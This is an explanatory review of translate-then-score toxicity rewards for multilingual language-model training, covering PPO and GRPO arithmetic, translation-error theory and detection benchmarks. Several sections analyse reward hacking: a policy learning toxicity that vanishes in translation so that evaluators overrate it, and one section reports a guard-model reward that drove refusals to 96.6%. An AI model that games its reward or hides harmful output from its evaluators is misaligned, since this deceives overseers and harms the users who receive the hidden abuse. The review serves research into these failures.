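# Translate-then-score rewards for reducing toxicity in multilingual language models

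## How a translated toxicity score becomes a training reward

Language models learn insults and abuse from the web text they train on. One way to reduce this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text, an automatic scorer rates it, and an update makes highly rated texts more likely. A translate-then-score reward extends this method to languages that lack a good scorer. A translation system translates each text into English, an English toxicity classifier scores the translation, and the training program converts the score into a reward.

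Text is translated into English before scoring because toxicity detection developed mainly in English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes English detectors as comparatively mature and those for other languages as uneven. One widely used public collection, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, offers about 160,000 labelled English comments for training. Its multilingual counterpart tests classifiers in six other languages, but the training labels are still in English. For *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) selected ten openly licensed test sets of human-written, human-labelled comments, which together cover 17 languages. The Hebrew set has 500 comments. Translation systems cover far more languages, and scoring a translation can catch abuse that a detector misses in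 the original. In a test cited in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw's own scorer, Perspective API, gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the same insult in English 0.97.

In this literature, toxicity means rude, abusive or hateful language, though the exact boundary depends on the annotators or classifier. Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its annotators could apply the label if a comment met either condition. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on such labels that gives a text a score *s* from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), which does not measure severity. Perspective's score reflects the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are, which is not true of any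 real forum. A reward built on the score inherits its scale, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.20 increases the reward as much as a drop from 0.20 to zero, even if a reader would not consider the two improvements equal.

Three more terms complete the apparatus. The policy is the language model in training. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and drawing tokens one after another produces an output *y*. The reward is the number that training tries to raise; with *T* for the translator, it is

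r(y) = 1 − s(T(y)).

With this reward alone, a policy that answers every prompt with the same bland sentence would score close to 1. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages this by penalizing the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

Using a toxicity score as a reward without translation is an established method. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 large with the reward 1 − Perspective(y), and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used the same formula. The *trl documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular training library, has a worked example that uses an open hate-speech classifier for scoring. More recently, *RL-IF* (2026) applies the method to GPT-Neo 2.7B with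 a pretrained classifier.

### One training step, with numbers

Suppose the target language is Spanish and the prompt reads "Mi vecino quiere plantar tomates en enero. Creo que" ("My neighbour wants to plant tomatoes in January. I think"). The policy samples a continuation: "no sabe nada de plantas". The translator returns "he knows nothing about plants". The English classifier, which never sees the Spanish, gives that sentence a score of, say, 0.30; it is a little disparaging, though hardly abuse. The reward is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. (All scores in this example are invented.)

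The reward can depend on whether the translator receives the prompt along with the output. Spanish often omits the subject pronoun, so "no sabe nada" can mean "she knows nothing" or, in polite address, "you know nothing". With the prompt, the translator can work out that the sentence is about the neighbour. Without it, the translator has to guess and might produce "you know nothing about plants". A classifier might well give that remark a toxicity score of 0.46 because it is aimed at the reader, and the reward would then be 0.54 for the same Spanish words.

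Whether a reward of 0.70 is good or bad depends on the prompt, so training usually relies on an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The advantage is positive for outputs that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse. The policy update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms relevant here, differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

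PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the text. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, the toxicity reward arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. At the first update the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero. If the policy later gives the tomato sentence half its original probability, the log ratio is −0.69. With β = 0.05, the adjustment adds 0.035, raising the total reward from 0.70 to 0.735. An output whose probability has doubled loses the same amount. The penalty therefore pushes the policy back towards the starting model's behavior, including its toxic outputs, and a larger β means the toxicity reward must be stronger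 to counteract it.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* credits to the *DeepSeekMath* paper, dispenses with the value model. *Think Natively* (2025) gives the motive as a large saving in training cost. The policy instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is the tomato sentence in a group of four:

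| Output | English translation | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sabe nada de plantas | he knows nothing about plants | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.38 |
| es una idea tonta | it's a silly idea | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.52 |
| es mejor esperar a la primavera | it's better to wait for spring | 0.02 | 0.98 | +1.04 |
| hace demasiado frío | it's too cold | 0.04 | 0.96 | +0.86 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.116. The update therefore makes the sentence about the neighbour's ignorance less likely and the advice about spring more likely, even though no output in the group would ordinarily be considered toxic.

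Each output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group, because the group supplies the baseline. If the translator had written "you know nothing about plants" for another output, the advantage of "es una idea tonta" would have moved from −0.52 to −0.11, even though its own translation and score stayed the same. The formula also magnifies small gaps, because it divides by the spread. In a group with rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the lowest output has an advantage of −1.41, slightly worse than that of the tomato sentence, which trailed its group by sixteen times as much. If all rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal. The Qwen Team (2025) dealt with a related problem in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by discarding, before training, every prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe.

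Both algorithms also limit how far a single batch can move the policy. They divide an output's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clip this ratio to a band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, lowering the tomato sentence's probability below 80% of its earlier value doesn't improve the objective any further. Clipping limits each update, while the KL penalty limits the combined effect of many updates. In the GRPO objective that *Mending the Holes* (2026) uses to train a translation model, the penalty is a separate term with weight β, outside the reward. *LANG* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, sets β to zero and calls this common practice. However, its reward checks answers against a known solution, which a toxicity score can't do.

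### Why any translator will do, and what it costs

Neural networks normally learn by passing an error signal backwards through every operation that produced it, which requires each operation to be differentiable. A translator that emits discrete words breaks that chain, and a commercial translation service keeps its internals private anyway. Neither fact matters here. The expected reward for a prompt *x* is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the probability π(y|x) times the reward r(y). Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of the expected reward is

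E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ].

Training differentiates only the policy, and the reward is a number that weights the derivative. That number could therefore come from a remote server or a person. The English experiments also used a remote service, Perspective. Current training software supports this arrangement. The *Reward Function* page in the documentation for swift, another training library, shows how to plug in custom reward code and run it asynchronously when it has to wait for an outside service.

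Translation will usually take up most of the scoring time, because a translator generates its English one token at a time, whereas a classifier such as BERT processes the finished text in one pass. The translators are also much larger. Those tested by Bell and colleagues included NLLB (3.3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), paired with classifiers built on far smaller networks such as BERT. A run with 64 prompts per update and eight outputs per prompt needs 512 translations for each update, or about half a million over a thousand updates. Rewarding each sentence separately would take even more computation. Wu and colleagues got better results by querying Perspective after every sentence and rewarding the change in score, but this required more queries. If each query also needed a translation, a five-sentence output would need five translations of increasingly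 long text. The translator might also word the opening differently each time, so some of the change in score could come from the rewording.

The translator can also fail. General-purpose chat models sometimes refuse to translate abusive text, as Bell and colleagues noticed in their tests. Refusals leave a gap in coverage in a moderation system, but they could be worse in a training loop. A polite English refusal is itself non-toxic, so a program that passed it to the classifier would give nearly full reward to the outputs that were too abusive to translate. The program has to detect refusals and discard or penalise the outputs that caused them. Fine-tuning the chat model on translation reduced refusals, but it could also make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training. Even a translator that never refuses may soften an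 insult until it is no longer toxic (lost toxicity) or add one that the original did not contain (added toxicity), and either error distorts the reward.

### Other ways to the same end

The most direct alternative is a native scorer, a classifier that reads the output in its own language. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier for 119 languages and dialects, as the reward for training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Used alone, it raised the refusal rate in the model's ordinary non-reasoning mode from 12.9% to 96.6%, so the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. A second alternative is a reward model trained on translated data. Qwen3Guard partly fits this description too, because multilingual safety data were so scarce that the team machine-translated existing examples into 15 additional languages. With this approach, translation errors affect what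 the scorer learns before the policy's training starts, and each later reward needs only one classifier call. However, someone has to build and validate the classifier, whereas a translate-then-score reward can use off-the-shelf parts. A third approach needs neither a translator nor a multilingual scorer during training. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward, on 24,576 English pairs. The share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from mGPT, a small multilingual model, fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average across 17 languages. A translated reward has to beat this result, at least for languages the model already represents much as it represents English; Hindi, Korean and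 Czech improved least. Other methods outside reinforcement learning include filtering the training corpus and steering the model's word choices as it writes.

### Perspective API and the scorers replacing it

Much of this research relies on Perspective API for its scores, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. In early December the service is still within its announced term, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and have archived its scores for 5.9 million text snippets. The archive cannot score new outputs, so after the shutdown nobody will be able to rerun an experiment that used Perspective to score outputs during training.

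Perspective had drawbacks as a reward even while it was available. It supported 18 languages, scored only the first 501 characters of a text and changed without version numbers. When researchers rescored the prompts of a standard benchmark with a later version, around 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic. Two training runs a year apart could therefore have rewarded different outputs, even though both used Perspective.

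To score the English translation, the nearest open substitute is Detoxify, a set of classifiers trained on Jigsaw's public data. Developers can download it and keep their copy unchanged, but according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free but, like Perspective, may change without a change of name. Most newer scorers are guard models, which are language models that check prompts or responses against a safety policy. They include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares all of these with its own guard, which has a 17-language variant.

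Guard models are not direct replacements for Perspective. Many return a label, whereas the formula 1 − s(T(y)) requires a graded score, and a binary reward cannot distinguish a mild remark from a nearly toxic one. Guard models also cover much more than toxicity. Qwen3Guard puts insults and hate speech under "Unethical Acts", along with misinformation, and has separate categories for weapons instructions and copyright, so a language model trained to satisfy it learns a wider set of rules. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) frames moderation as a yes-or-no question about a policy the user supplies, and a developer could write one about toxicity alone. As Hartmann and colleagues object, this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt. A training run is then reproducible only if its developers publish that prompt and the exact model version.

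## What theory predicts when translation errors enter the reward

A reward can be wrong because the translator changed the text or because the classifier misjudged the English. Let t(y) be the toxicity, from 0 to 1, that readers of the original language would assign to output *y*. The ideal reward would be 1 − t(y). The translate-then-score reward, 1 − s(T(y)), exceeds it by t(y) − s(T(y)). Now imagine that English readers rate the translation too, and call their rating u(T(y)). Adding and subtracting it splits the excess:

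t(y) − s(T(y)) = [t(y) − u(T(y))] + [u(T(y)) − s(T(y))].

The left bracket is the translation error, which is positive when translation removes toxicity and negative when it adds toxicity. The right bracket is the classifier's error on English. Suppose Spanish readers rate an insult 0.9, English readers rate its softened translation 0.4, and the classifier gives that translation 0.3. The reward is 0.7 when it should be 0.1. Translation accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 excess, so even a perfect English classifier would remove only a sixth of it.

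The two errors can also cancel. If the softened translation keeps a swear word, a classifier that reacts to any profanity might score it 0.8, and the reward of 0.2 would be nearly right. Replacing that classifier with a more accurate one would then make the reward worse.

How an error varies between outputs matters more than its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere. Such a reward still ranks outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any error that all outputs for a prompt share. A classifier that overestimates the toxicity of every translation from Hindi by 0.1 therefore does no damage as long as the policy answers Hindi prompts in Hindi. If some outputs in the group switch to English, the error gives them an advantage over the Hindi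 ones.

### Random noise and learnable error

Most research on faulty rewards concerns mathematics and code, where a verifier, such as an answer checker or a set of software tests, gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on the correct reward, and systematic if it also depends on the content of the prompt or output, such as a keyword.

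Random errors mainly weaken the signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, set out the arithmetic. If a verifier wrongly accepts a share ρ₊ of bad outputs and wrongly rejects a share ρ₋ of good ones, the average reward gap between good and bad shrinks to

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

of its true size. A scorer that randomly passed 20% of toxic outputs and failed 10% of clean ones would have J = 0.7. Theory predicts slower learning while J is positive, no learning at zero and learning in the wrong direction below zero. Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only a delay.

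Translation errors are mostly systematic. A translator that softens a particular slur once will probably soften it again. Sampling a fresh translation each time does not remove this bias, because training responds to the average reward. If the translator loses the slur in 60% of attempts, outputs with that slur still receive a higher reward on average than other toxic outputs.

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a correct verifier, both models' average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. With "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off early at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. With "python" it fell to 0.6%, because that word brought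 code-like text and an arbitrary answer, whereas "Certainly" introduced ordinary working.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues use the trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing it would have under the correct reward. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out. A slur that disappears in translation has a negative conditional advantage by definition. If a tenth of outputs are toxic and the correct reward is 0 or 1, that advantage is −3. The main protection is therefore the slur's rarity, but the experiment does not show how rare a slur must be. Its candidate triggers appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial outputs, and prompts chosen to provoke abuse could make a slur at least that common.

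When translation adds toxicity, the reward acts like a verifier that rejects good answers, and this kind of error has milder effects. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. By analogy, if a policy's harmless idioms sound rude in English translation, the policy would learn to avoid them. Its text would become blander, and perhaps lose some dialect, but not more toxic.

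The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another run, the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer. When it accepted near misses on only one side, its initial error rate was lower but training went worse, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed in the same direction. A scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore not enough to establish whether it is safe to train against.

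### When two outputs share one translation

Translation can remove toxicity completely. Spanish has a neutral word for a South American, "sudamericano", and a slur, "sudaca". Suppose a translator T renders both "mi vecino es sudamericano" (y₁) and "mi vecino es un sudaca" (y₂) as "my neighbour is South American". Then T(y₁) = T(y₂), so s(T(y₁)) = s(T(y₂)) for every classifier *s*. More training data or a larger network cannot help, because the classifier receives the same input for both. The best it can do is return the average toxicity of all outputs with that translation. If 2 of 92 such outputs contain the slur, the average is about 0.02, and all 92 earn a reward of about 0.98.

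*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training with human evaluators who see only part of what a system did. Such training maximises how good the visible part looks. The paper proves that if the resulting policy falls short of the true optimum, it makes evaluators overestimate it more than they would an optimal policy, sacrifices real performance to look better, or both. Similarly, a model trained on translated text could produce toxicity that is lost in translation, so that its output is overrated, or avoid harmless idioms because they translate badly. The proof assumes a reward learned from human comparisons, so it applies to a fixed classifier only by analogy.

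To see how a translation error can affect a GRPO update, suppose the four outputs in a group receive rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The first two are clean, the third is openly toxic, and the fourth contains a slur that the translator dropped. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.346.

| Output | Reward received | Advantage | Correct reward | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
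| Clean | 0.9 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1 |
| Clean | 0.9 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1 |
| Openly toxic | 0.1 | −1.73 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Toxic, slur lost | 0.9 | +0.58 | 0.1 | −1 |

The update reinforces the hidden slur exactly as much as the clean text. Because of the error, it also reinforces the clean outputs less and penalises the openly toxic one more. These figures use the formula in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by the group size minus one gives +0.5 and −1.5, with the same signs.

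Later in training, openly toxic outputs become scarce, and a typical group might contain three clean outputs and one hidden slur. If all four receive a reward of 0.9, the advantages are zero and nothing changes. If the slur's translation reads slightly more blandly and receives 0.95, its advantage is +1.73 and each clean output gets −0.58. Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a difference of 0.05 produces as strong a signal as the open insult did earlier.

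### Where training settles

One update says little about where training ends. With a KL penalty, the end point has an exact formula. The objective, which Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, also use for training across languages, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model,

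π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

−β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z.

The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the exponential of the reward as evidence. Two outputs with equal rewards then have equal evidence, so training does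 not change their relative odds.

Suppose the starting model's outputs are 90% clean, 8% openly toxic and 2% lost-toxicity, with rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. At β = 0.2, the ratio of openly toxic to clean outputs falls to exp(−0.8/0.2), or about 0.018, of its starting value. After rescaling, the policy's outputs are 97.7% clean, 0.16% openly toxic and 2.17% lost-toxicity. True toxicity has fallen from 10% to about 2.3%, but 93% of the remaining toxic outputs score as clean. A developer who relied on the English scores would see toxicity fall from 8% to 0.16%, a fiftyfold reduction, when the true reduction is about fourfold.

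Lowering β makes the policy follow the reward more closely, but as openly toxic text disappears, the share of outputs whose toxicity is lost in translation rises slightly, from 2% towards a limit of 2/92, or about 2.2%. The outcome is much worse if these outputs receive slightly higher rewards than clean ones, as they might if the translator turned abuse into unusually bland English.

| β | Openly toxic | Lost toxicity, if its reward is 0.90 | Lost toxicity, if its reward is 0.95 |
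|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | almost none | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| 0.02 | almost none | 2.2% | 21% |
| 0.01 | almost none | 2.2% | 77% |

In the last column, total toxicity is lowest near β = 0.2, at about 2.9%. Below roughly β = 0.03, the trained policy is more toxic than the model it started from, although its average reward is higher than at any larger β.

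Vojnovic and Yun showed that GRPO's stationary policies, the ones that further updates leave unchanged, do not follow the exponential formula. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, and its penalty behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. Equal rewards still give equal advantages, so the odds between clean and hidden-slur outputs stay fixed when their rewards are equal. But a small reward premium has far more influence than under the exponential formula. If the only outputs are clean ones with a reward of 0.90 and lost-toxicity ones with a reward of 0.95, and β is 0.04, the trl default that Vojnovic and Yun cite, the exponential formula gives lost toxicity a share of 7%. Applying their analysis of GRPO to the same case gives about 96% for groups of two and over 99% for very large groups, because the size of the reward gap cancels out. These GRPO figures are an upper extreme,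 since real classifier scores also vary among clean outputs, which would weaken the effect.

Some training runs omit the KL penalty, as *LANG* does for reasoning. Without the penalty (β = 0), if clean and hidden-slur text earn equal rewards, every mixture of the two is optimal and the result depends on the path training took. The reward favours neither removing hidden slurs nor adding them. This case therefore does not support the stronger claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that optimisation systematically forces a policy into the evaluator's "null space", meaning changes that the evaluator cannot register.

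### What the three-type model leaves out

The calculation assumes that all outputs of the same type earn the same reward, that the translator and classifier stay fixed, and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also treats the types as separate, so lowering the probability of an open insult does not directly change the probability of a hidden one.

Exact optimisation is unrealistic because a policy can learn only from outputs it samples. The run described earlier has 512 outputs per update and a thousand updates, so a policy that starts with hidden slurs in 2% of its outputs would produce about 10,000 such outputs. An output with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear, however high its reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a wrong reward on a sufficiently improbable output barely changes the policy, even with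 exact gradients, which take every possible output into account. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee weakens in long runs.

Under the same analysis, many cases of added toxicity count as benign. A clean output that wrongly receives a lower reward than the policy's average will generally lose probability, but this matters little as long as other good outputs remain. Policy updates favour outputs that are already common, so training can stall for a long time on text that is merely acceptable. A wrong reward can even help if the translator makes a common, mildly disparaging phrase sound worse than it is, because the low reward can push the policy towards cleaner text.

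Generalisation between types could make the prediction too pessimistic or too optimistic. In the model that Shang and colleagues analyse, each output has a list of numerical features, and an update that changes one output's probability also moves the probabilities of outputs with similar features. If the policy represents a hidden slur much like an open insult, punishing the insult would also make the slur less likely, even though the slur itself earns a high reward. Li and colleagues give some reason to hope for this, since they found that preference training on English pairs alone cut toxicity in 17 languages. But a slur in an otherwise courteous sentence may share more features with courteous text, in which case rewarding courteous text would make the slur more likely. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt, so their results cannot establish which effect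 would be stronger in a real multilingual model.

### Over-optimisation as a general result

The reversal in the last column of the table, where true quality improves and then declines while the reward keeps rising, is an instance of reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. Its preferences trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers optimised language models against those proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

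R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each proxy. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the decline set in later.

Random noise alone could not explain that decline in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. If the noise variance is a quarter of the gold variance, for example, the expected gold score rises by 0.8 points for each point gained on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, though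 they warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Later work found the same pattern outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A difference of 0.05 between the two reward columns in the table is enough to produce two of these shapes.

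An upper limit on the reward gives some protection against translation errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. A toxicity reward cannot exceed 1, which rules this case out. The paper's reassuring result for milder errors requires the error to be independent of true utility. Translation errors that remove toxicity don't meet this condition, because only toxic outputs have toxicity to lose.

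A different penalty might better restrain the growth of rare outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio between new and old probabilities, often preserved more true reward than KL divergence in benchmark environments for reward hacking. The three-type example suggests why. At β = 0.2, raising lost toxicity from 2% to 77% adds 33 times as much KL divergence as removing the open toxicity, but about 340 times as much χ² divergence. The penalty would still not reduce the original 2%.

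Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present the newest scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once data is the limit, moving further from the starting model risks over-optimisation, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. Their gold model judged the outputs directly, not translations of them. In a translated reward, more labelled English comments would reduce only the classifier's part of the error, because a slur removed in translation never reaches the classifier.

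## Tests on human-written comments, scored before and after translation

Several research groups have scored comments that people posted online for toxicity, translated them into English and scored them again. These studies test only the scorer, since none of them trained a language model with the scores as a reward. In the largest comparison, translation usually made toxic comments easier to tell from harmless ones, but two studies that included Portuguese found that it sharply lowered the toxicity scores of Portuguese comments. Both findings can be true if the original scores were too high, and there is good evidence that many of the Portuguese scores were.

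### Seventeen languages compared by ranking

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues paired five translators with four English-language classifiers. The translators were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned for translation, Gemma 3 4B and the dedicated translation system NLLB. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect scorer reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between toxic and non-toxic and can compare classifiers whose scores are distributed differently.

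The native classifiers were either matched or unmatched. Matched classifiers were trained on comments from the same collection as the test comments (the paper calls this in-distribution). Unmatched ones were trained on other data, such as social media posts when the test used comments on videos. Most languages have no matched classifier, so the unmatched comparison is closer to what a developer would face. The table gives the best AUC in each condition, with languages ordered by their number of documents in FineWeb2, a large web collection.

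| Language | Web documents (millions) | Native, unmatched | Native, matched | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
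| Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 190 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 333 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Translation beat the unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It beat the matched classifiers in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish) and lost to them by more than 0.01 only in Russian.

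In the six languages from Kannada to Hindi, however, even the best scorer did worse than guessing. Four of translation's 13 wins come from this group. Five of the six languages share one dataset, MACD, so its labels or the kind of comments it contains may be the cause. If someone had swapped the toxic and harmless labels, for example, the scorer with the lowest AUC would be the best one. Translation still wins in nine of the other ten languages, all but Arabic, so the main finding holds for languages with plenty of text. For low-resource languages, where a translated reward would be most useful, the unmatched comparison provides almost no evidence.

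Bell and colleagues plotted the gain from translation against the amount of web text in 12 languages, using toxic-bert as the English classifier and a single multilingual classifier throughout. The gain rose with the amount of text for all four translators plotted. But the low end of the plot consists entirely of the same six languages in which neither method worked, which complicates the paper's account of when translation helps. Amharic, which the plot leaves out, goes against the trend because it has the least text of all and the highest AUC after translation. That result comes from 1,501 comments and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

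The gain also rose with translation quality, more steeply for NLLB than for Llama. This comparison covers seven languages. The quality scores come from an automatic estimator applied to a general translation benchmark, not to the toxic comments, so a translator could score well and still soften insults.

Bell and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, prompting it to label each text toxic or not toxic. Labels alone cannot be used to rank comments, so they compared accuracy instead. In six of seven low-resource languages, the judge was more accurate on the translation than on the original, and toxic-bert on the translation was also more accurate in six of seven. These seven languages are Amharic and the six where toxic-bert ranked comments worse than chance, so higher accuracy there is hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so its results provide little evidence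 about the much stronger models that could act as judges now.

### How much the choice of pipeline matters

The comparison favors translation because its best score in each language came from up to 20 combinations of five translators and four English classifiers, against one to three unmatched native classifiers. If 20 equally good combinations differed only by sampling error, the best score would be too high by almost two standard errors, or about 0.05 for the 500 Hebrew comments and 0.014 for a set of 6,000. The true effect is probably smaller, because all the combinations score the same comments and their errors are correlated. This effect could explain a narrow win, as in Tamil, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.10 in Portuguese or 0.21 in Ukrainian.

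Translation showed its largest advantage in Ukrainian, but it may have been compared with a weaker classifier than necessary. The Ukrainian test comments come from the TextDetox 2024 collection, and so does the training data of one of the classifiers that read Ukrainian. By the paper's own definition, that classifier should count as matched, but the results list no matched score for Ukrainian.

As a check, Bell and colleagues used the same multilingual classifier on the originals and the translations. It still did better on the translations in 12 of 16 languages. A difference between classifiers can't explain this result, but they still picked the best translator for each language, so up to five translations were compared with one original.

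The best pair of translator and English classifier varied by language. GPT-4o was the best translator in nine languages, Llama 3.1 8B in six and its fine-tuned version in two, and each of the four classifiers was the best in at least one language. A developer needs labelled comments in the target language to find the best pair, and with enough of them could train a native classifier instead. Without labels, the developer has to choose a pair without testing it in that language and will get lower scores than those in the last column of the table.

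### When the translator refuses

*Translate, then Detect* used a separate classifier, Minos, to count how often Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate a comment, accepting only classifications with more than 95% confidence. Its charts show refusal rates of up to roughly 20% for Thai, at most about 5% for eight languages including Hindi, Spanish and German, and well under 1% for the rest.

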